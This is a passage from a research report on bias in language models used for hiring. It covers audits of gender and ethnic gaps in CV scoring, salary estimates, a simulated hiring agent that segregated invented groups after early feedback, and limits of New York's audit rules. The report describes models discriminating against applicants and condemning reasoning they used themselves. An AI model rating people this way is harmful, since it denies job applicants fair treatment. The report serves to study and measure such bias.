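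For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. This would work badly for ChatGPT's ratings in Lippens's experiment, where the median was 70 and 42% of applicants scored exactly that. If an applicant's score fell from 70 to 50 because of her name, the impact ratio would stay the same, because neither score is above the median. If such falls caused the whole 2.2-point gap for site managers, 11 in every 100 women would have lost 20 points. If the employer interviewed only applicants who scored at least 60, all of these women would have lost their interviews without changing the impact ratio.

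The ethnic categories would hide more, because Dutch, White American, Eastern European, Arab and Turkish applicants would all count as White. New York's rules take these categories from the EEO-1, a form on which American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC's *EEO-1 Component 1 Instruction Booklet for OMB Review and Public Comment* (2023) defines White as having origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa.

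If each of the nine origins had the same number of applicants and the cutoff were 75, close to the median rule's, this combined White group's selection rate would be about 11% lower than the rate for Dutch names alone. Impact ratios measured against the combined group would be about 0.91 for Asian, 0.93 for Hispanic and 0.95 for Black applicants, compared with 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85 when measured against Dutch names. Eastern European names, which lost the most points, would have no ratio of their own.

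The EEO-1 form also sorts employees into ten job categories, such as professionals, sales workers and labourers. If auditors had to report impact ratios for each category, some differences between jobs would show up, although results for site managers could still be hidden by those for other managers. The ratios would also be less precise because each group would be smaller. Enforcement is a more immediate problem. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

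## Do other language models show the same pattern across jobs?

Other language models tend to favour men more in male-dominated jobs than in female-dominated ones, which matches the gender pattern Lippens reported. But many of them prefer women overall, so in male-dominated jobs that preference often shrinks without becoming a preference for men. The ethnic pattern Lippens reported has been tested much less. Only one of the audits below reports how ethnic gaps change with working conditions, and none reports results on language requirements.

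### Choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, took 332,044 advertisements from the Indian government's job portal and asked six small models whom to call for an interview. The choice was between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", and the models saw no CVs. Most of the analysis concerns Llama-3.1, a model from Meta, which recommended the woman in 41% of the advertisements where it made a choice. The share varied by occupation:

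| Occupational group | Women recommended |
|---|---:|
| Construction and extraction | 31.2% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 31.3% |
| Production | 35.7% |
| Community and social service | 46.6% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 47.7% |
| Personal care and service | 49.8% |

The interaction effect between construction and personal care is 18.6 percentage points. But Llama-3.1 chose the woman slightly less than half the time even in personal care, so it had no bias against men there.

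Llama-3.1's choices resembled those of Indian employers. About 2% of the advertisements asked for a man or a woman, and the model recommended more women in the occupational groups with more requests for women, with a correlation of 0.84. Across more detailed occupations, the correlation was 0.48. The model still sorted men and women into different occupations when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi dropped the advertisements that stated a preference.

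If "equally qualified" means equally productive, an employer who discriminates only statistically should be indifferent between the candidates. Signal reliability is then 1, so the group priors drop out of Phelps's formula and the woman should have the same chance in construction as in personal care. On this reading, the results contradict pure statistical discrimination.

But an employer might take the phrase to mean only that both candidates have the right education and experience. The employer would then rely entirely on beliefs about men and women to judge their other skills. If those skills make up 40% of productivity in a construction job and the employer expects men to average 10 points higher on them, the employer would still expect the man to be 4 points more productive overall. The model's choices might also reflect what the employer seems to want. Llama-3.1 recommended a man for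 87% of the advertisements that asked for men and a woman for 90% of those that asked for women, and it may respond to hints of a preference in the others. A recruiter who acted on such hints would be following the employer's taste, regardless of the recruiter's own beliefs about the candidates.

The size of the gap is also poor evidence of how strong any belief is, because a recruiter who thought men were very slightly better at construction work and had to name one candidate could pick the man every time.

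**Wages.** To compare pay, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cutoff so that it recommended women for half of the advertisements. They then compared posted wages in the two halves, using the 36% of advertisements that gave a salary:

| Model | Women chosen | Women chosen with "Mr." and "Ms." in reverse order | Wages in jobs where the model recommended women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 57% lower |
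| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% | 13% lower |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 9% lower |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 9% lower |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 16% higher |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 48% lower |

Five of the six models steered women towards worse-paid jobs. According to the paper, most models also favour men, but this depends on the order of the candidates. Averaged over both orders, Granite, Llama-3 and Gemma favour women, Qwen and Llama-3.1 favour men, and Ministral is close to even. Ministral's large wage gap needs particular caution because its choices depended heavily on the order.

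In Llama-3.1, the wage gap seems to come from the choice of occupation. The gap changed sign when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared jobs in the same occupation and state, and it disappeared when they also controlled for job requirements and job type. So there is no sign that this model penalises women for applying to a better-paid job as such.

Within an occupation, Llama-3.1 was also more likely to recommend women for full-time jobs than for part-time jobs or internships. This doesn't fit Lippens's finding that ChatGPT was biased against men in part-time jobs. For other job conditions, Llama-3.1 followed more familiar stereotypes, associating remote work, morning shifts and flexible schedules with women, and travel and night shifts with men.

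### A preference for women that depends on the job

Models given full CVs often favor women. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. It gave each model every pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so differences between the CVs could not create a gender gap. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 chose women more often than men, and women were chosen more often in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant.

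This preference did vary by occupation. The models chose the woman more often in professions where women make up a larger share of US workers, with a correlation of 0.48. That share accounts for about a quarter of the variation between professions. Some of the rest is probably chance, because each profession's figure comes from only about 440 choices.

If women's advantage in hiring were plotted against their share of each job, the line would slope upwards for these models, as Galos and Coppock's does for human recruiters. But it would be so much higher that women would have an advantage, or at least parity, even in jobs with very few women. Beliefs about particular jobs could explain the slope. They don't explain the line's height well, because a belief that women are better at both carpentry and nursing is hardly a stereotype about either job.

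*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a general preference for women in the same family of models that Lippens used. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious American CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Women scored 0.45 points higher than comparable men. When they split the jobs at the median female share, women scored significantly higher in both halves. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary of the published version, reports the same preference in four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

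These results are evidence against a general penalty for women in male-dominated jobs, but they don't rule out the pattern Lippens described. Splitting the jobs into two halves could hide one or two jobs in which women did worse. Women could also have a much larger advantage in one half than in the other.

Wang and Wu (2024) tested ten models in *JobFair* and found that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. The bias was largest in healthcare, a field where many women work.

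There is less evidence of a penalty for women in men's jobs. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score software developers for freelance projects in France. About 90% of the developers on the freelance platform have men's names, so the job is clearly gender-atypical for women. Across 172,800 combinations of profile and project, a woman's name raised the score by 0.002 on a 10-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

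### The wording of the advertisement

The way an employer describes a job may matter more than its title. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 40 advertisements in two styles. Half used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small models rated from 1 to 10 how well each job suited a candidate who differed only in stated gender:

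| | Agentic advertisement | Communal advertisement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Gap (men minus women) | +0.13 | −0.42 |

The relevant figure is the interaction effect, the 0.55-point difference between the wording's effect on women's scores and its effect on men's. Kitahara and Yamaguchi instead emphasise that the wording significantly affected women's scores but not men's. The reported effect sizes imply that the interaction is roughly two to three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the experiment had only 20 advertisements in each style.

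The titles also differed between the styles, with "Regional Director" for an agentic job, for example, and "Patient Care Coordinator" for a communal one. When the models were given only the title, neither men's nor women's scores changed significantly between the styles. When they were given only the description, women still scored 0.69 points higher for communal jobs. This result fits poorly with the idea that the models just hold a prior about women in each named occupation. It fits better with a prior about skills, because the description indicates which skills the job needs, but it also fits role congruity theory. To distinguish a prior about skills from a reaction to the job's masculine image, a researcher would have to change an advertisement's tone while keeping its list of tasks fixed.

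The question put to the models may also have encouraged stereotypes. A job can suit someone because they would do it well or because they would like it, but only a belief about how well they would do it concerns productivity.

### Salary estimates favour men

Even models that prefer women as candidates estimate higher salaries for men. Keita and colleagues prepared male and female versions of 2,484 CVs from 24 occupational categories and asked five models what each applicant should earn. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

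In a smaller experiment with 300 of the CVs, Keita and colleagues varied the gendered descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

| Model | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
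| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

The descriptions convey information about an applicant's work as well as gender, because a "technical lead" does different work from a "people manager". For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the whole gap in this experiment. In the other three models, a man's name and pronouns raised the estimate even when the descriptions were the same. With the senior HR expert's instructions, the effect of the name and pronouns was significant only in Llama.

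A salary estimate is also a poor measure of believed productivity. If employers pay women less than equally productive men, a model that predicts pay accurately will give lower estimates for women even if it rates them as equally productive.

Keita and colleagues' main results average over the 24 categories, and the models had no vacancy to consider, so these gaps can't show whether bias depends on the job. The gap was larger in eight of the ten combinations when the models were told to base the estimate on the name only, which resembles Phelps's prediction that the gap grows when the reader gives the CV less weight. But the models still received the whole CV, and the instruction may have prompted them to use gender.

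### Ethnic gaps and the quality of the job

An and colleagues found a racial penalty for Black men but not for Black women in GPT-3.5's scores. Compared with White men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, White women 0.22 higher and Black women 0.38 higher. The average gap between Black and White applicants was 0.07 points, because Black women's advantage over White women offset just over half of Black men's disadvantage. A prior for race that is the same for both genders can't produce this result, so the model would need something like a separate prior for each combination of race and gender.

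Black men scored lower both in jobs with many Black workers and in jobs with few. But all 20 jobs were entry-level, and the study doesn't compare jobs with better and worse working conditions, so it doesn't test the claim about favourable jobs.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also tested for racial bias by varying the wording of advertisements for the same job titles. One version promised equal opportunity. The other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, which can be coded ways of excluding minorities.

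| Candidate | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

The cultural-fit wording lowered non-White candidates' scores more than White candidates' scores, and the study concludes that it penalises non-White candidates. But White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, so the change mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had under the equal-opportunity wording. The experiment kept the same job titles and didn't vary pay or hours, so it doesn't test job quality either.

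Results by profession show no consistent direction. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants, especially in IT and business development, while Llama 3.3 penalised them, particularly in finance. All these fields have many well-paid jobs, so a tendency to penalise minorities in better jobs would not explain both results. These gaps are also the largest among many combinations of model, group and profession, so some may be due to chance.

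**Remote and full-time work.** Hoffmann and colleagues come closest to testing job quality. They varied whether freelance projects were remote or on site, and full-time or part-time, while keeping the daily rate at €400. Men with Arabic names did as well on average as men with European names, but they and women received slightly lower ratings for remote projects. The researchers report that the model was stricter about experience for full-time projects, but they mention no larger penalty for Arabic names.

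Remote work is a favourable condition for many people, so the first result could count as weak support for Lippens's pattern. But clients also find remote workers harder to supervise. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that distance increases uncertainty and so amplifies taste-based bias. However, a gap that grows with uncertainty is more typical of statistical discrimination, since a client who simply disliked Arab freelancers might mind them less at a distance.

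The same data contain another sign of statistical discrimination. Arabic-named freelancers with an ideal profile scored 0.026 points lower than European-named ones, but their penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller, so an Arabic name slightly helped inexperienced freelancers. The theory predicts this reversal when one group's CVs are less reliable. However, weak platform reputations hurt Arabic-named freelancers more. All these differences are tiny on a 10-point scale.

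*A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to Lippens's in language. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, EuroLLM and the Dutch model Geitje for bias by gender and country of origin, using either first names or explicit descriptions. *Evaluating Dutch Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Burema, 2025) describes the task as deciding whether to hire someone, with prompts written by hand. All four models showed some bias, and their answers also depended on how the prompt was phrased. This suggests that bias in Dutch was not limited to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but a finding of overall bias can't show whether it is worse in jobs with good conditions or high language demands.

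### Why the audits disagree

The measured bias depends a good deal on whether models choose between candidates or rate them separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models chose women 56.9% of the time, but when the same models rated each CV separately, they scored women only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men. If score differences followed a normal distribution, that would put the woman ahead in about 54% of comparisons. A negligible difference in scores can therefore become a noticeable difference in who gets the interview when a model chooses between two similar candidates.

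The task can reverse which gender a model favours. DeepSeek's models preferred women in the paired comparisons, but a man's name and pronouns raised DeepSeek's salary estimate in Keita and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o-mini also preferred women as candidates but gave higher salaries to men. The added descriptions explain GPT-4o-mini's higher salaries for men, so its conflicting results come from the information in the CV at least as much as from the task.

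The results also depend on how explicitly the application states gender. Adding a line that gave the candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen by the 22 models from 56.9% to 58.9%. When neutral labels replaced names, the models chose men and women equally often. By contrast, in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, gender was the only information the models had about either candidate as an individual, so there was little else to outweigh stereotypes about the job.

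Newer models don't differ from older ones in a consistent way. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less gender and racial bias in recent models, though bias by educational background remained. But Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, successive models of the same size from the same company, were biased in opposite directions in the Indian study. GPT-3.5 also penalised female site managers in Lippens's study but favoured women in both halves of An and colleagues' sample. Model generation can't easily explain that difference, but the two studies also differ in language, country and choice of jobs, any of which could be responsible. Even the audits published in 2026 used models released in 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5.

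*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another audit of CV screening, blames the mixed evidence partly on studies that test a single condition and rarely check that their method could detect a bias if there were one. Few audits have included the job conditions that would test the ethnic half of Lippens's pattern:

| Study | Task | Bias against women in men's jobs and men in women's jobs | Larger ethnic bias in favourable or language-intensive jobs |
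|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choice without CVs | Partly: Llama-3.1 favours men most in male-dominated jobs, but doesn't favour women in personal care | Untested |
| *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* | Choice between two CVs | Partly: preference for women grows with female share, but doesn't reverse | Untested |
| An and colleagues | Score | Fails for women, who score higher in both halves of the jobs | Untested; all jobs are entry-level |
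| Wang and Wu | CV assessment | Partly: bias against men is strongest in healthcare | Untested |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Score for how well a job suits a candidate | Appears with gendered descriptions, but not with titles alone | Untested; only the wording varies |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Untested; no vacancy, and men's estimates are higher overall | Untested |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Score | Fails on average for female developers | Weak support from remote projects, none reported from full-time ones; language untested |
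| Burema and colleagues | Hiring decision in Dutch | Overall bias only | Overall bias only |

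## Is what a model learns from text the same as what an employer believes?

Everything that shapes the employer's decisions in the theory has only a loose counterpart in a language model that rates CVs:

| | Employer in the theory | Language model rating a CV |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How productive each group's applicants are | Which words tend to occur with a group's names and pronouns |
| Signal | A CV, weighted by its reliability | The same CV, with whatever weight training happened to produce |
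| Payoff | Profit from good hires, losses from bad ones | Usually none in the prompt |
| Feedback | Sees how the people it hired perform | None between requests, but possibly some within a long task |

A model could therefore produce the gaps that the theory predicts without estimating anyone's productivity.

### What text records about women and jobs

During pre-training, a model can better predict whether a sentence about a site manager continues with "his" or "her" if it has learned how often writers refer to site managers as men. Whether women do the job well is relevant to the prediction only where the text discusses it.

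Statistical discrimination theory depends on the productivity of the women who apply for a job. The share of women who hold the job is a poor guide to that productivity. How often text pairs women with the job is an even less direct guide, because it can differ from the share who hold it.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared how often male and female words appear alongside occupations in text with men's and women's real shares of the American workforce. They used Dolma, the published training data of the language model OLMo. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that named the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and women were generally rarer in the text than in the workforce.

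The gender balance of words in the training text still varied across jobs in a familiar order. It was 37 percentage points from even in construction, or about 87% male, but only 10 points from even in administrative support. In text that OLMo wrote before any post-training, the figure for construction rose to 43 points, and Thaler and colleagues concluded that the model slightly amplified the imbalance. Part of the increase may come from their method. They counted the training text sentence by sentence, but they discarded any text by the model that mentioned both genders, which makes the remaining texts look more one-sided.

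Writers also tend to leave out what readers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme studied this "reporting bias" in 2013 by counting word sequences in text. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats their example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text was a worse guide to the colour of objects that have one typical colour than of objects that come in several, presumably because people rarely write that grass is green.

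Writers are also more likely to specify a worker's gender when it is unusual, as in "female site manager" or "male nurse". If 100 out of 1,000 site managers are women, and writers specify the gender of half the women but only 5% of the men, the text will contain 50 female site managers and 45 male ones, so women will appear to be the majority. Pronouns would still give roughly the right share, because English writers can hardly avoid them. Models are trained on both kinds of evidence, and according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), they overcome reporting bias only to some extent.

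In Dolma, the general shortage of women seems to outweigh this effect. But reporting bias could also distort what text implies about ability. A newspaper is more likely to profile a woman who runs a big construction site than one who does an ordinary job on a small one. A model could then learn that female site managers are rare and that they are unusually good, and these two beliefs would push its rating of a woman's CV in opposite directions.

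### Do current models match the labour market?

Older language software represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words found near it. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that occupations with a larger share of women tended to be closer to female words in these lists. Researchers now usually ask a model to invent workers, then count how many are women.

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models create over 1.5 million fictional American workers in 41 occupations. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99% of them. These results exaggerate real gender differences between occupations, but they are weak evidence that the models' beliefs are exaggerated. A model that puts the share of women among nurses at 85% might still produce a woman every time, because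 each request is for one nurse and a woman is the most likely answer.

The models got the majority gender wrong in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation. In 20 of these, most of the invented workers were women, although most real workers are men. Women are 23% of American chefs, for example, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs the models invented. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found an even stronger tilt toward women in stories by ten models about 106 occupations. Men made up less than 20% of the characters in the median occupation, compared with 47% of real workers.

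Models' ranking of occupations by share of women has proved more stable than the overall share of women they produce. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 for stories about people in 15 occupations. It overrepresented women relative to official statistics, except in the most male-dominated jobs, and carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Even before post-training, OLMo 3 overstated the share of women in nearly all of the 84 occupations tested, whereas the older OLMo that Thaler and colleagues studied had understated it at that stage. The two studies also used different prompts, so the reversal may not be entirely due to the model.

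Models can give different results when asked directly about gender roles than when they write about people in those roles. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to five general-purpose models, whose answers correlated with the survey at 0.81 on average. But when models wrote scripts and other media about people in these roles, the results shifted towards men by 0.72 on a scale from −2 to 2.

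The shift towards men was large in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. When the prompts were in English, the shift for the three countries outside the United States was much smaller and not significant. None of these studies tested Dutch, the language of Lippens's prompts, so they can't show which associations influenced ChatGPT's ratings of his applicants.

A model can also strongly associate a job with one gender without encoding anything about how well women do it. In the official statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women in the same occupation. In three of the four models, the typical pay gap between invented men and women in the same occupation was zero. Pay is an imperfect measure of productivity, but these models evidently linked jobs strongly to gender without linking the rarer gender in a job to lower pay.

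### How much weight does the CV get?

A statistical discriminator should ignore information about a group if it doesn't help predict productivity, and rely on it more as it becomes more informative.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested whether four recent models behave like this. In a medical task, the models chose which of two fictitious patients should have priority. Some details always predicted a patient's risk. Others varied with a hidden group, as a postcode varies with ethnicity, and Wu and Xiao controlled how strongly these predicted risk. The models first saw 80 patients with their risk scores, enough for a careful reader to work out how strongly each detail predicted risk. Wu and Xiao then switched one patient's group-linked details to the other group's values and measured how much this changed the model's choice. For comparison,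 they fitted a statistical learner, a Bayesian regression, to the same 80 patients.

When the group-linked details predicted nothing, the learner ignored them on average, but switching them changed the models' probability of choosing the patient by 21 to 29 percentage points. As the details became more informative, the learner's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points, while the models' reliance hardly changed. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when it should have been 0 and 21 when it should have been 23, so the second figure was nearly right only by coincidence.

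A model that behaved like this in hiring would show gaps where a statistical discriminator would show none. But some of the reliance seems to come from how the details were labelled. Three of the models relied on them significantly less when arbitrary codes replaced ordered labels such as "level 1" to "level 4". The result may therefore apply better to neighbourhood scores or income bands on an application than to names, which have no such order.

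### What could make a model cautious?

Lippens explained ChatGPT's ethnic bias in favourable jobs partly by recruiters' fear of a costly hiring mistake, but ChatGPT lost nothing when it made a bad recommendation. In Aigner and Cain's version of the theory, the weight an employer gives to risk, k, is zero if the employer has nothing to lose. Less reliable information about one group then produces no average gap between groups.

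The model might instead imitate cautious recruiters. Its training text includes job advertisements, advice for managers and arguments about who deserved a job. If recruiters in that text are stricter with minority applicants for permanent daytime jobs, a model that predicts what a recruiter would say will be stricter too. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that some employers state their preferences outright in Indian job advertisements, although many jurisdictions prohibit this.

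A language model can learn to reproduce recruiters' decisions without learning the reasons for them. One recruiter may reject an applicant out of dislike, another because of a belief about the applicant's group, and a third because a client asked for it, and all three may write the same sentence. The distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination may therefore describe the people who wrote the text better than it describes a model trained on it.

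If imitation explains the bias, models should be biased roughly where recruiters are. This prediction holds well for gender but less well for ethnicity, because field experiments have found little sign of Lippens's ethnic pattern among human recruiters. Training text could still contain a pattern that recruiters' behaviour lacks, for instance if people write about discrimination mostly when a good job is at stake.

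The wording of an advertisement could also have this effect. Advertisements for better jobs may ask more often for polish or cultural fit, and language of this sort lowered non-White candidates' scores more than White candidates' in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment. The bias would then depend on the wording rather than the hours or the contract.

An experimenter could keep the vacancy the same and vary only the stated cost of a bad hire. One prompt might say that the employer can dismiss the new worker at any time, and another that a bad hire will cost a year's salary. If the ethnic gap were the same with both prompts, caution about hiring mistakes would be unlikely to explain it. A larger gap with the second prompt would show that the model responds to the stakes, but it might still be imitating recruiters who respond to them.

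### Learning from its own hires

In Arrow's model, employers' low expectations of a group discourage its members from training, which confirms the expectations. A language model does not normally adjust to workers' choices, because its weights (the numbers it learned from data) stay fixed while employers use it. If many more women trained as site managers, employers might eventually notice, but the language model would rate women as before until its developer updated it. People who expect the model to reject them still have less reason to train.

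Models can also learn within a single task, because they can use earlier parts of a conversation. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that this can create discrimination between made-up groups. Each model acted as a hiring consultant in a fictional town with four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It filled 40 vacancies one at a time, choosing each time from four applicants, one per group, and was told after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

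The vacancies were of four kinds, according to whether people associate the job with warmth and with competence. Doctors score high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers and childcare aides score high on only one. Wu and colleagues measured segregation with an index:

segregation = 2 − average over groups of H(p_g), where H(p_g) = −Σ_j p_gj × log₂ p_gj.

Here p_gj is the share of group g's hires that are in jobs of kind j, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the hires are spread. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four kinds of job, and 2 if each group is hired into only one kind. A group with nine of ten hires in one kind of job and the tenth in another would score 1.53.

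| Who chose | Segregation index |
|---|---:|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants in an earlier study | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

All the newest models segregated the groups more than people did, and within each model family, newer and larger models did so more than their predecessors. Models that scored better on BBQ, a standard test for social bias, tended to segregate the groups more.

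Chance mostly determined which jobs each group got in the town. The first group a model tried for a certain kind of job usually succeeded, and the model then kept choosing it. One unlucky early hire could count against a whole group. The assignments also varied a lot between runs, so the invented names can't explain most of the segregation. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning was a partial exception. Its assignments were more alike from run to run, and it linked certain names to certain jobs even before it had any feedback.

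The models could gain little by experimenting, because always hiring the same group worked 90% of the time. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, most models tried more groups and segregated them less. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned in writing first, but was still 1.23 when it didn't.

In another version the groups did differ, with success rates of 75% to 90% depending on the job. After 40 hires, two models picked the best group for a kind of job only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Wu and colleagues blame this on too little exploration. But a perfect learner would also have made many mistakes. Each kind of job came up about ten times, and it would take roughly 50 hires from each group to be fairly confident of even the largest difference, between 75% and 90%.

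**Remedies.** Most of the obvious ones did little:

- Written reasoning reduced segregation slightly in most models, often by no more than chance could explain.
- A higher temperature made a significant difference in only one of four models.
- Telling the model to be fair, or that the town valued diversity, helped some models but not reliably.
- More information about each person helped in a similar task, the resettlement of refugees. Age and education together lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42, although neither should matter.
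- A bonus for variety worked best. The first hire from a group in a given kind of job earned an extra point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Almost every model except Gemini then segregated less than random assignment would.

The bonus changes the model's objective, so it can work even if the model still rates the groups the same way. But when some groups really were better at certain jobs, the bonus led to fewer successful hires. By contrast, segregation stayed high in the refugee task and a similar military task, where the models earned no points and were prompted only to maximise successful placements.

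With real ethnic labels and stereotyped jobs, GPT-4o segregated the groups about as strongly as before, but in much the same pattern every time. Associations it had brought to the task now mattered more than early luck. This learning could not have affected Lippens's results, because he sent each application in a separate request, but it could affect a hiring agent that keeps a record of its past choices and their outcomes.

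### How to compare a model's beliefs with the facts

To judge whether a model's beliefs about each group are accurate, a researcher first has to find out what they are. The simplest way is to ask the model and check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, did this for gender and occupation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one of them a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated the chance that each was the doctor, and gave a new estimate after learning that, say, the woman had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule gives the answer they should have reached:

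P(woman is the doctor | she operated) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × n),

where p is the chance before the news, d is the share of female doctors who operate and n is the share of female nurses who do. GPT-4o's typical estimate that the man was the doctor was 73%, so p is 0.27. If d were 30% and n were 1%, the answer would be 92%. But both models nearly always put n at exactly zero, which makes the answer 100% whatever p is. In Phelps's terms, they treated the signal as perfectly reliable, so the group prior dropped out.

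The models' answers came close to this but depended on the order of the questions. Claude answered 100% every time if it had first estimated how many doctors and nurses operate, and typically 95% if that question came last. A researcher who asks the questions in only one order may therefore mistake an effect of that order for a belief.

Both models also gave responses condemning a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models' own answers had used the same kind of reasoning. This is a little unfair, because if nurses never operate, as those answers had claimed, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the person is wrong. The strength of the condemnation is still a warning, since a model that condemns such statements may also give answers that deny a belief about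 women that affects its ratings.

A version for hiring would have to ask about productivity. The researcher could describe an applicant with a certain CV and ask the model how likely he or she is to be doing the job well after a year, using separate requests for men and women and several wordings of the question. Repeating this with stronger and weaker CVs would show how much the estimate depends on the CV, and so give a value for r. Phelps's formula would then predict the rating gap in each job. If the actual ratings showed a different pattern, the stated beliefs couldn't have caused it.

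The researcher would test accuracy by comparing the believed differences with real performance in many jobs. If the two are equal on average, the beliefs are accurate. If the believed differences go in the right direction but are too large, they fit the idea that stereotypes exaggerate a kernel of truth. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) has applied this idea to models' views of political groups. The data would be hard to find, because employers have performance records only for the people they hired, and they may have held one gender to a higher standard when hiring.

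Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) recorded this activity while a model read sentences by self-described experts and novices, and used the average difference between the two to measure perceived expertise. Shifting the activity toward "novice" cut the share of IT applicants that Gemma-2-9B would hire from 78% to 53%, so the measure captures something that affects hiring. The paper reports that the measure varied with gender and race even where the models' answers did not, but it is inconsistent about whether these differences are statistically significant. The measure may reflect confidence as well as competence, because it is based on how people describe themselves.

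### When should text produce the theory's pattern?

Suppose a model treats the share of women that text suggests for a job as evidence of how good women are at it. A simple version of Phelps's formula would then be

gap_j (women minus men) = (1 − r) × λ × (s_j − s₀).

Here s_j is the share of women that the text suggests for job j, λ is how strongly the model turns that share into a difference in expected productivity, and s₀ is the share at which it favours neither gender. Let r be 0.5 and λ be 10 points:

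| | Job with 10% women | Job with 80% women | Interaction effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s₀ = 0.40 | −1.5 | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| s₀ = 0.05 | +0.25 | +3.75 | 3.5 |

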